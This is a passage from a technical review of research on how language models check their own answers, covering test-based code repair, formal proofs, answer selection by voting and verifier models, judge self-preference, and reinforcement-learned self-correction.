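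If these figures describe GPT-4's first programs, its HumanEval tests passed about 84% of correct programs and 5% of incorrect ones, while its MBPP tests passed about 89% of correct programs and 70% of incorrect ones. The MBPP rates are close to those in the example of a shared misreading, but tests that cover too few cases could also produce them. When 80% of programs are already correct, revision helps only if it fixes incorrect programs at more than four times the rate at which it breaks correct ones, which is difficult with tests as weak as the MBPP ones.

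Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, on 50 of the harder HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% with a single attempt and 68% with the full method. Without tests it solved only 52%, apparently because nothing signaled when to stop, so it kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no written explanations it solved 60%, the same as with a single attempt. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so these results are suggestive at best.

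In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave the model tests instead of having it write them. They gave it all ten tests for each function on TransCoder, which involves translating C++ functions into Python, and one of the three tests for each problem on MBPP. After a failure, the model explained its program line by line, compared the explanation and the test results with the task, and wrote a new version. They then repeated the experiment without running any tests, so the model had to judge its program from its own explanation.

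| Model and task | First program | Debugging without running tests | Debugging with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5, TransCoder | 89.1% | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3% | 78.0% | 90.4% |
| Codex, MBPP | 61.4% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6% | 68.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8% | 76.0% | 80.4% |

Most of the gain required running the tests. Without test results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were usually too confident in their first programs. The TransCoder gains depend on oracle labels, because the tests that ended the loop also determined the score. That is less of a problem in translation than in writing code from a description, because anyone translating a program can run the original to find the correct outputs.

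### Repair or a fresh attempt?

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing programs with writing new ones independently, again with reliable tests supplied. They allowed both methods the same total number of programs, counting first programs and repairs together.

On 300 APPS problems, whether GPT-4 did better by repairing programs or by writing fresh ones depended on how it divided its attempts. Ten first programs with one repair each solved 5% more problems than 20 fresh programs, but two first programs with ten repairs each solved 3% fewer than 22 fresh ones. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of first programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right, which the model can then fix. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally from repair on the same problems, and only when it started from many programs.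 Counting programs slightly favours repair because it leaves out the explanations the model also has to write, but the trends were the same when the researchers counted tokens.

The self-debugging results look more favourable to repair. On Spider, a set of database questions, Codex did better by debugging from 8 samples than by drawing 32 without debugging. But Spider comes without tests, so the extra samples could only add votes for an answer. Extra samples are much more valuable with a reliable test, because the test can pick out a correct program even if only one sample is correct.

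Even a reliable failure report doesn't show why a program is wrong. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain the errors in 40 failing GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 produced a working repair 33.3% of the time from its own explanations and 52.6% from the programmers' explanations. On competition problems, the figures were 3.7% and 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers, and GPT-4 never expressed doubt.

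### How good are model-written tests now?

By 2024, models could beat Reflexion's HumanEval score in a single attempt. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.1% for GPT-4o and 94.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Debugging with correct tests still helped these models. On a version of MBPP with more thorough scoring, two rounds raised Claude's score from 77.0% to 86.0% and GPT-4o's from 76.5% to 83.1%.

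When models debugged programs using their own tests, debugging worked poorly on HumanEval and MBPP but showed some promise on harder competition problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that gave wrong verdicts, which meant a model had to recognise faulty feedback as well as act on good feedback. Debugging may also help more on harder problems because fewer of the first programs are correct, so there are fewer correct programs for revision to break.

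Tests that a model wrote for itself gave better results when the expected outputs were left out. The model still chose the inputs, but instead of a pass or fail it received the values of the program's variables at each stage of the run and looked for where they went wrong. This improved results on both easy and hard problems. The method keeps the information that comes from running the program and drops the model's predicted outputs, which are the part of the test most likely to be wrong.

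Tests are harder to write for large software projects. The widely used benchmark SWE-bench pairs real bug reports with the code they refer to, but its standard version withholds the human-written tests (*TDFlow*, 2025), so systems working on it often write their own. *REAgent* (2026) checked such tests against human developers' fixes. A correct test for a bug had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and a correct test of existing behaviour had to pass on both. Only 13% of tests met this standard when a model wrote them directly. With *REAgent*'s method, which adds guidance and repeated rounds, the average ranged from 23% to 46%, and more rounds produced a larger share of correct tests.

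*REAgent* argues that even imperfect tests can substantially improve a model's fixes. This can work because a test only has to pass correct fixes more often than wrong ones. But a test with the wrong expected result can make fixes worse. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that such a test can steer repairs away from the actual bug.

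Some recent methods therefore allow for the possibility that the tests are wrong. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model may change either the program or the test after a failure. It can therefore correct a bad test, but it can also rewrite a good one to fit a bad program. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses CodeT's idea and uses agreement with a set of candidate programs to discard invalid tests. This filter, too, would miss a misreading that most of the programs and tests share.

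### Training on programs that pass

Developers also use model-written tests to decide which programs to train on. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) examines what kinds of programs this selects. The researchers had a large model, DeepSeek-V3, write problems, programs and tests. They then trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of the programs, along with a fixed set of other material, and measured how well it wrote code.

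In one study, experts examined the tests that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for 300 programs from the problem descriptions alone, which were the simplest tests in the study. They found that 21% of the test sets were both correct and complete, and another 54% were correct but missed cases. Of the programs that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. The verdicts from the model's tests agreed with those from the experts' tests barely more often than chance would produce, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Junior and senior experts agreed with each other at 0.77.

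Filtering the training data with two tests instead of one raised the trained model's average score by 3 points. Requiring a third and fourth test lowered the score, and the extra tests removed hard problems much faster than easy ones. A model is more likely to write a test with the wrong expected result for a hard problem, which makes even a correct program fail. Losing hard problems seems to matter a lot. In a separate comparison that required programs to pass only 60% of their tests, training sets with more hard problems produced scores 6 points higher than sets with more easy ones.

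Requiring programs to pass 60–80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring them to pass every test, but only if the tests were demanding. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the requirement to 70% reduced the score by half a point with the simplest tests and raised it by a point with tests aimed at unusual cases. Requiring a pass on every test discards correct programs and unusual solutions, but a lower requirement lets in bad programs when the tests are weak.

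Correctness still mattered. Gureja and colleagues trained two models on solutions to the same problems, one on programs that passed 85% of their tests on average and the other on programs that passed 5%. The first model scored 3 points higher. This difference is modest given the large gap in pass rates, which suggests that choosing good problems may matter as much as filtering their solutions.

### Separate questions, search engines and calculators

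Most answers aren't programs, so a model needs another way to divide the check into smaller parts. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers those questions, and revises the draft where the answers conflict with it. In the "factored" version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt without seeing the draft, so it can't copy the draft.

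Suppose someone asks for physicists born in Vienna, and the model's draft includes Ernst Mach, who taught there but was born near Brno. If asked separately where Mach was born, the model may well answer correctly, because naming him in the question provides a cue. This is again the difference between recognition and recall, and it makes the method best suited to lists of facts. On the reasoning questions that Samanta and colleagues used, the method added less than a point.

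If the model has learned the wrong birthplace, it will give the same wrong answer to both questions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for specialised fields such as engineering, where a model's knowledge may be thin or out of date, so Chain-of-Verification may confirm an error.

*CRITIC* (2023) adds outside information to the checking step. The model answers, checks the answer with tools such as a search engine or a program interpreter, writes a critique from the results, and revises until it finds no more faults. A search can supply a birthplace that the model never learned. But the model still decides what to look up, whether to trust the page it finds, and what the result means for its answer. A calculator has the same limitation, even though its arithmetic is reliable.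 If a problem requires dividing a distance by a speed and the model multiplies them instead, the calculator will only show whether the product is correct.

### Formal proof

A proof can cover every case, including inputs that no test tried. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules, the definitions and results already proved. For the formal statement, Lean is in practice a sound verifier, like the programs that check Blocksworld plans, so a proof it accepts can be trusted even if the author is unreliable or many earlier attempts failed.

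But Lean checks only the statement it receives. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. A formal version is

$$\forall n\; \exists p > n \text{ such that } p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are both prime}$$

If the author leaves out "$> n$", the statement is trivially true, because the pair 3 and 5 works for every $n$. Lean would correctly accept that proof, but it wouldn't show that there are infinitely many such pairs. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express what the author meant. This is usually far less work than checking a long proof, though it takes expertise.

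When a model writes both the statement and the proof, one misreading can affect both, as it did with the tests in the sorting problem. Making many attempts increases this risk because statements that accidentally claim too little are easier to prove, so they will be overrepresented among the successes.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some of the results have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version.

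The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. Lean rejects a step that a sign error has made invalid, so the faulty proof had presumably not been checked in Lean. Some of the revisions repaired faulty arguments, which Lean would also catch. Others clarified the conditions under which a result holds. Those conditions are part of the theorem's statement, and Lean can't check whether an author has chosen the right ones.

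Mathematicians can therefore concentrate on whether each formalised theorem matches the claim in the manuscript. They have to check the arguments for the other results line by line, which can take months for a major result. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted wants laboratories to publish formal proofs whenever possible, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports. The group has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Specialists also have to judge whether a result is new and whether it matters, because a formal proof doesn't establish either.

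## Can a model pick its own best answer, and would another model pick better?

Most questions have no proof checker or reliable set of tests. A system that samples many answers to such a question can return the most common one, or it can have a model judge them. The judge can be the model that wrote the answers or a different one.

### Producing a right answer and choosing it

Selection needs at least one right answer to choose from, and researchers call the share of problems with at least one right answer coverage. If each answer to a problem has probability $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right is

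$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer in 100 samples, and is almost certain to produce one in 1,000.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. But they picked out the successful attempts using the same tests that score the benchmark. The 56% is therefore coverage, the share of bugs that at least one attempt fixed, and a user without those tests wouldn't reach it.

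For mathematics there were no such tests, and selection barely improved with more samples. On 128 MATH problems, the coverage of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting an answer: majority voting, taking the answer scored highest by a reward model (a network trained to score answers), and voting weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The additional 9,900 samples per problem produced right answers to about 20 more problems, but selection got only about one more problem right.

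Coverage can overstate a model's ability, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer. Guessing at random among four options gives a 90% chance of hitting the right one within eight tries. Guessing is less of a problem when the answer is a number. The researchers read 105 GSM8K solutions that ended in the right number and found sound reasoning in 96 of them, which a good verifier could have recognised.

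### When voting fails

Majority voting picks the model's most common answer, even if that answer falls short of a majority. If 20% of a model's answers are right and no single wrong answer makes up more than 10%, voting will find the right one given enough samples. If 30% are right and 40% give the same wrong answer, more samples make voting more likely to pick the wrong one. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as samples increase, the accuracy of voting converges to a limit that depends only on how the model distributes its answers. Ties aside, this limit is the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most likely one.

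A verifier can raise the limit. Suppose the system discards the answers that a verifier rejects and then counts the rest. The verifier accepts right answers at rate $t$ and the most common wrong answer at rate $f$, and these answers make up shares $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ of the samples. The right answer then beats the wrong one if

$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{right}}}$$

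If the right answer has a 30% share and a wrong answer has 40%, a ratio just above 1.33 is enough. If the right answer's share is only 1%, the ratio has to exceed 40. *Inference Scaling Laws* concludes that weighted voting has a higher limit than plain voting whenever the scores are better than random. That may be true across a whole test, but a slightly informative verifier won't make weighted voting pick the right answer on a problem where that answer is rare.

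### Checking each answer many times

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) describes an AIME question that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in only one of 200 solutions. The question asks how many triples of non-negative whole numbers add up to 300 and satisfy a second, longer equation. The answer is 601, but 124 of the solutions gave 1, which is the count if you find only the triple 100, 100, 100. The model then checked every solution 50 times. It approved the 601 solution in 98% of the checks, and approved no solution that gave 1 in more than 36%. Choosing the solution approved most often therefore gave the right answer, while a vote weighted by approval rates would very probably still have returned 1.

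In each check, the model rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looks for errors. If the leading solutions score within five points of one another but give different answers, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair. In each comparison, it finds where the two solutions diverge and decides which is right at that point. The table shows how many questions Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly. LiveBench is a collection of recent questions, and its coverage figures are sums of its subtask results.

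| Test (questions) | One answer | Vote among 200 | Checks only | Checks and comparisons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The clearest gain over voting was on LiveBench Reasoning, a set of logic puzzles. On MATH, the checks alone did slightly worse than voting because the model approved solutions too readily, giving its top three solutions to a problem an average score of nearly 90%. Comparing solutions closed that gap. This fits the earlier finding by Tyen and colleagues that models are poor at locating errors, since a disagreement between two solutions suggests where to look for one. All these figures come from single runs, and a test with 15 questions is weak evidence on its own.

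Spending the same money on more votes wouldn't have closed the gap. On these tests, voting with 1,000 samples scored within two questions of voting with 200, and on AIME, 10,000 samples did no better than 50. Checking 200 solutions 50 times each, at about 13,000 tokens per check, takes 130 million tokens, or about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Dropping weak solutions after ten checks reduced this to $200. Using a cheaper model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, for the checking reduced it to $12, but also removed the advantage over voting in mathematics, with 456 right on MATH and 119 on LiveBench Math. On the logic puzzles, checking with Flash kept some of the advantage, with 84 right against 75 for voting.

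In the GSM8K experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, adding samples eventually made the verifier choose wrong answers more often. Zhao and colleagues report instead that, among problems with at least one correct sample, Gemini chose correctly more often as the number of samples grew. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also well written, and so easier to confirm. But they left out the questions that voting already answered correctly, so the trend doesn't show whether extra samples made the verifier choose wrong answers on those.

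Without such detailed instructions, models from 2024 were weak verifiers. On a small test built from difficult cases left over from the experiments, GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the right solutions and 69% of the wrong ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, accepted every right solution and 31% of the wrong ones.

### Right answers that newer models don't choose

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini write eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems. At least one answer was right on 47 problems (54.7%). When the model chose among its own answers, it was right on 36 (41.9%). Jain calculates that it recovered 36% of the improvement that sampling made possible, which implies that a single answer would have been right on about 30 problems. The model therefore gained about six problems by choosing among its answers and missed another 11 that it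 could have gained. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43% of the possible improvement. Majority voting didn't fix this because the answers varied too much.

GPT-5.4-mini's single-answer score of about 35% is low for a 2026 model. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, solved 61% of the AIME problems in tests by Samanta and colleagues. GPT-5.4-mini may have done little reasoning before answering, and the gap might be smaller if it reasoned for longer.

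Jain also argues that the gap widens as models improve, because the stronger of the two generators had the larger absolute gap, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The effects of outside verifiers were so small that they could easily be chance. A stronger verifier from another family improved selection by 3.5 percentage points, or about three problems out of 86, and a weaker one made it worse by 2.3 points, or about two problems. The direction is plausible, since small verifiers also lowered the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model when Song and colleagues paired models with one another.

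### Verifiers from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues compared self-verification with verification by other models on a much larger scale, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine benchmarks cover logical formulas, sudoku, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and four sets of questions about science, society and everyday life. Each verifier reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting an answer. The researchers measured verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. Pooling can distort this measure.

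The main results cover 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging answers by other models in their family, and most from judging answers by models in other families. Models that solved more problems were no better at improving their own answers. They accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

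Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers, and verification helped less, when the generator's solutions resembled the verifier's own. They conclude that verifiers are biased towards reasoning like their own, and recommend using a verifier that reasons differently from the generator.

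The model families in this study overlap. The DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so 17 of the 21 models derive from Qwen. The comparison also doesn't separate family from strength, because when a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weak models and have more errors to remove than its own.

This could produce a large difference without any bias. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If the generator is right 30% of the time, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to 56%, a gain of 26 points. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the same filtering raises accuracy to 96%, a gain of only six points.

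### Stronger generators make less visible mistakes

Strong models may have accepted more of their own wrong answers because those answers are harder to reject. Room for improvement can't explain the difference. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. To compare the generators' errors fairly, they used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer from each generator per problem.

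Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers, including those from other model families, also missed more errors when the generator was stronger. In the examples the researchers examined, weak generators' answers contained contradictions, while strong generators made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. A strong model would therefore approve many of its own wrong answers even without a bias toward them, which may explain much of what Lu and colleagues attribute to similarity.

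Verifiers accepted right answers less often on harder problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the results. On a hard problem, its own solution is probably wrong, so it rejects the right one. This makes selection worse on the hardest problems, where right answers are already rarest.

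A better verifier doesn't always help. On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more problems also judged answers better, almost in proportion. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which models accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o had its largest advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when it judged answers from weak or middling generators on problems of medium difficulty. With Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, verification added ten points at most.

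This also means that a small generator with a good verifier can nearly match a larger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter version. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

### Do reasoning models already check their answers?

Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains from self-verification. Models trained to reason at length may already check their work while solving a problem. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which gained more from self-verification.

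This explanation would also account for the high false positive rates. Suppose a model's first attempts are wrong on 40 of 100 problems, and it fixes 30 of these errors before it gives an answer. Its own checking has already missed the remaining ten. If it checks again in much the same way, it will probably miss most of them again, while a model with different weaknesses might catch some.

But counting phrases is a weak test. The list includes "mistake" and "wait" on their own, so a word problem about someone waiting for a bus could count as self-checking. Even a genuine "let me check" doesn't mean the model found an error or changed its answer. With only four model families, it is also hard to separate the effect of checking from their other differences. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were among the most accurate, so they had less to gain anyway.

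Tsui's experiment provides some independent support. Adding "Wait" after an error led models to correct mistakes they would otherwise have left, so the word can start a real check. A more direct test would be to run the same model with and without long reasoning, which Qwen3 allows, and see whether self-verification helps more when long reasoning is off. Counting how often answers change after a checking phrase would also help.

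Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after the later stages of training. Training raised the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2 points on average and that of the Qwen3 models by 35.4 points. Afterwards, both families accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification, but they became more useful as verifiers for other families. This fits the explanation, though it would also happen if the trained models made fewer and subtler errors.

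Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with pre-training computation, but this need not conflict with these results, because only the relative gap grew and verifier gain is absolute. If filtering raises one model's accuracy from 50% to 55% and a stronger model's from 90% to 92%, the absolute gain falls from five points to two, while the relative gain, measured as a share of the original errors, doubles from 10% to 20%.

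The studies also used different models and token limits. Song and colleagues mostly used base models and limited answers to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for a model to check its work as it goes. Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and drew their main conclusions from models with further training. Both results could therefore be right. Pre-training may make a model a better verifier, and training it to reason may then lead it to use much of that ability before it gives an answer.

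Gains were higher for logical formulas, sudoku and both sets of mathematics problems than for matrix multiplication or questions that depend on knowledge. Checking a matrix product, unlike checking a sudoku, usually means calculating the answer again. The advantage appeared mainly when models judged other models' answers, and self-verification added little on any of the nine benchmarks.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

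Models often choose their own answer over another model's, and they may be right to do so if their answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their answers with those of seven others, without being told which model had written which. Each comparison ran in both orders, because models can favour whichever answer comes first.

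When the strongest models chose their own answers, they were usually right. On MATH problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. The second figure matters more for selection, since a verifier is useful only when it catches errors. Writing out longer reasoning before the verdict made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers.

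The 86% doesn't prove that the model favours its own work, because the same mistake might have fooled it in anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is merely bad at the question, it should choose the substitute about as often as the model's own answer. The paper applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

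The size of the effect varied a good deal between models. On a set of open-ended requests, a panel of other models decided which answers were better. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers 39% of its vote on average, only 7 points more than it gave other models' worse answers. Gemma 2 9B gave its own worse answers 44%, which was 23 points more than it gave other models', so about half of its apparent preference remained after this comparison. In the Qwen2.5 family, the difference grew from 5 points in the 7-billion-parameter model to 12 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

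Even this control may not isolate a preference for one's own work, because it matches answers on whether they are wrong but not on how hard the error is to spot. A large model's substitutes will often come from weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found. Some of the excess in the larger Qwen models could therefore arise because their own errors are subtler. Some self-preference probably exists, but it is smaller than the early studies suggested. A system that switches to another verifier to avoid it may still approve many of the same wrong answers.

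### Combining several weak verifiers

Several verifiers together might be good enough even if no single one is, provided they make different mistakes. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used a method called Weaver to combine 33 reward models and language models, none larger than 72 billion parameters. A plain average would give a bad verifier as much weight as a good one, so Weaver estimates how reliable each verifier is, mostly without known answers.

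It does this by looking at how often the verifiers agree. Suppose verifiers $i$ and $j$ make their mistakes independently, and a share $p$ of the answers is right. Let $c_{ij}$ be the share of answers that both accept, minus the share they would both accept by chance given how often each accepts. Then

$$c_{ij} = p(1-p)(t_i-f_i)(t_j-f_j)$$

where $t$ and $f$ are again the rates at which a verifier accepts right and wrong answers. Two verifiers can agree more often than chance only if both are picking up whether the answer is right. With three verifiers, the three pairs give enough equations to work out each difference $t-f$, apart from its sign, and the verifiers' overall acceptance rates then give $t$ and $f$ separately. Weaver fits all the pairs at once. It needs known answers for about 1% of the problems, mainly to estimate $p$.

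As in filtering, an acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$, while a rejection multiplies them by $(1-t)/(1-f)$. If 30% of answers are right, an acceptance from one verifier with $t$ = 80% and $f$ = 40% raises the probability to 46%. Acceptances from three such verifiers raise it to 77%. But if the three always make the same mistakes, the true probability is still 46%, and Weaver will count their shared errors as evidence of reliability.

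The table shows the results when Llama 3.3 70B generates 100 answers per question. GPQA Diamond is the most carefully reviewed part of GPQA, and the two MMLU sets contain multiple-choice exam questions.

| Method | MATH | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Self-verification | 78.1% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
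| Average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

On all four tests, self-verification, which here follows the method of Zhao and colleagues, did no better than a single answer and worse than voting. Their gains with Gemini evidently don't carry over to every model. Llama may be a worse verifier, or the method may need its full number of checks and comparisons.

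Weaver came close to coverage on three of the four tests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored a version that groups questions by the share of right answers among the samples. A system without known answers couldn't calculate that share, so any part of the gain that depends on it wouldn't be available in practice. The known answers also come from the test set, though they cover only five to ten questions.

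Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes far more computation than voting, so the researchers trained a single 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined scores. On GPQA Diamond, it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a small fraction of the computation. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, so the test questions were similar to those it had learned from. It may do less well on unfamiliar ones.

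## Can models be trained to check their own work?

Most researchers so far have taken a model's judgment as given and looked for better ways to use it. Developers can also try to train the model to judge better. The main methods all use outside information during training, such as reference answers or experts' grades, and remove it afterwards. These methods would be most valuable if the model could then check answers to problems nobody has solved, but that ability is also the hardest to test.

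### Checking learned from right answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reread and revise its reasoning although its developers never told it to. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The developers started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3, and had it write several solutions to each problem. A program rewarded the solutions whose final result matched the known answer. The model also had to follow a set layout, but the reward didn't depend on how it reasoned.

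The training method compares each solution with the others in its group. If $r_j$ is the reward for solution $j$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantage of that solution is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right solution then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If the eight attempts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

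During this training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the solutions became much longer. At one point, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In one solution to an equation with nested square roots, it squared both sides twice, broke off with "Wait, wait", and started again from the original equation.

Guo and colleagues write that self-checking seemed to emerge during reinforcement learning, but the base model, DeepSeek-V3, already did some of it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the model wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" in its answers to 500 MATH questions before this training. Reinforcement learning made self-checking more frequent, but solutions with more of it were not necessarily more accurate. This is weak evidence that checking doesn't help, since a model may check more often when a question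 is hard.

A better reason to doubt that all this checking helps is that training applies the advantage to a whole solution. It therefore reinforces everything in a correct solution, including passages that made no difference to the answer. If correct solutions happen to contain more rereading, the model will learn to reread more, whether or not rereading corrects any errors.

### How often does the checking change the answer?

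Lu and colleagues counted checking phrases, which can't show whether a check changed anything. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tracked the answers instead. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another model marked every place where the reasoning reached an answer to the problem. People reviewed 426 of these marks and agreed with 94%.

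More than 90% of the passages between one answer and the next only confirmed the earlier answer. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90% figure is less bad than it sounds, because most first answers to the easier problems were right, and a perfect checker would confirm all of those. The share of errors that the later passages removed is more informative. If a model's first answers were right 70% of the time, a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points would remove between 5% and 12% of its errors. That is a small improvement for up to half of the tokens. But all eight models became more accurate, whereas the models that Huang and colleagues prompted to review their answers either didn't improve or got worse.

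The study also leaves out checks a model makes before it reaches its first answer. If a model notices a sign error halfway through a calculation and fixes it, Kang and colleagues count the fix as part of producing that answer. Their results therefore show that models gain little from rechecking a finished answer, but not that checking during the work is useless.

They also tested what a model learns from examples of this rereading. They took correct solutions in which the answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the solutions off at the answer's first appearance, its second, and so on up to its sixth. They trained two smaller models on each set, using 28 million tokens per set. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of this gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, and only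 0.3 points from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that the additional passages show the model other ways to solve the same problem. The small effect on correction isn't surprising, because the solutions were right even when cut at the first answer and so contained hardly any corrections to imitate.

### Rewarding the correction itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had earlier tried to train models directly to correct their own answers, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had a model answer a question, then told it that there might be an error and asked for a new version. Before training, revising its answers this way lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 41.4%.

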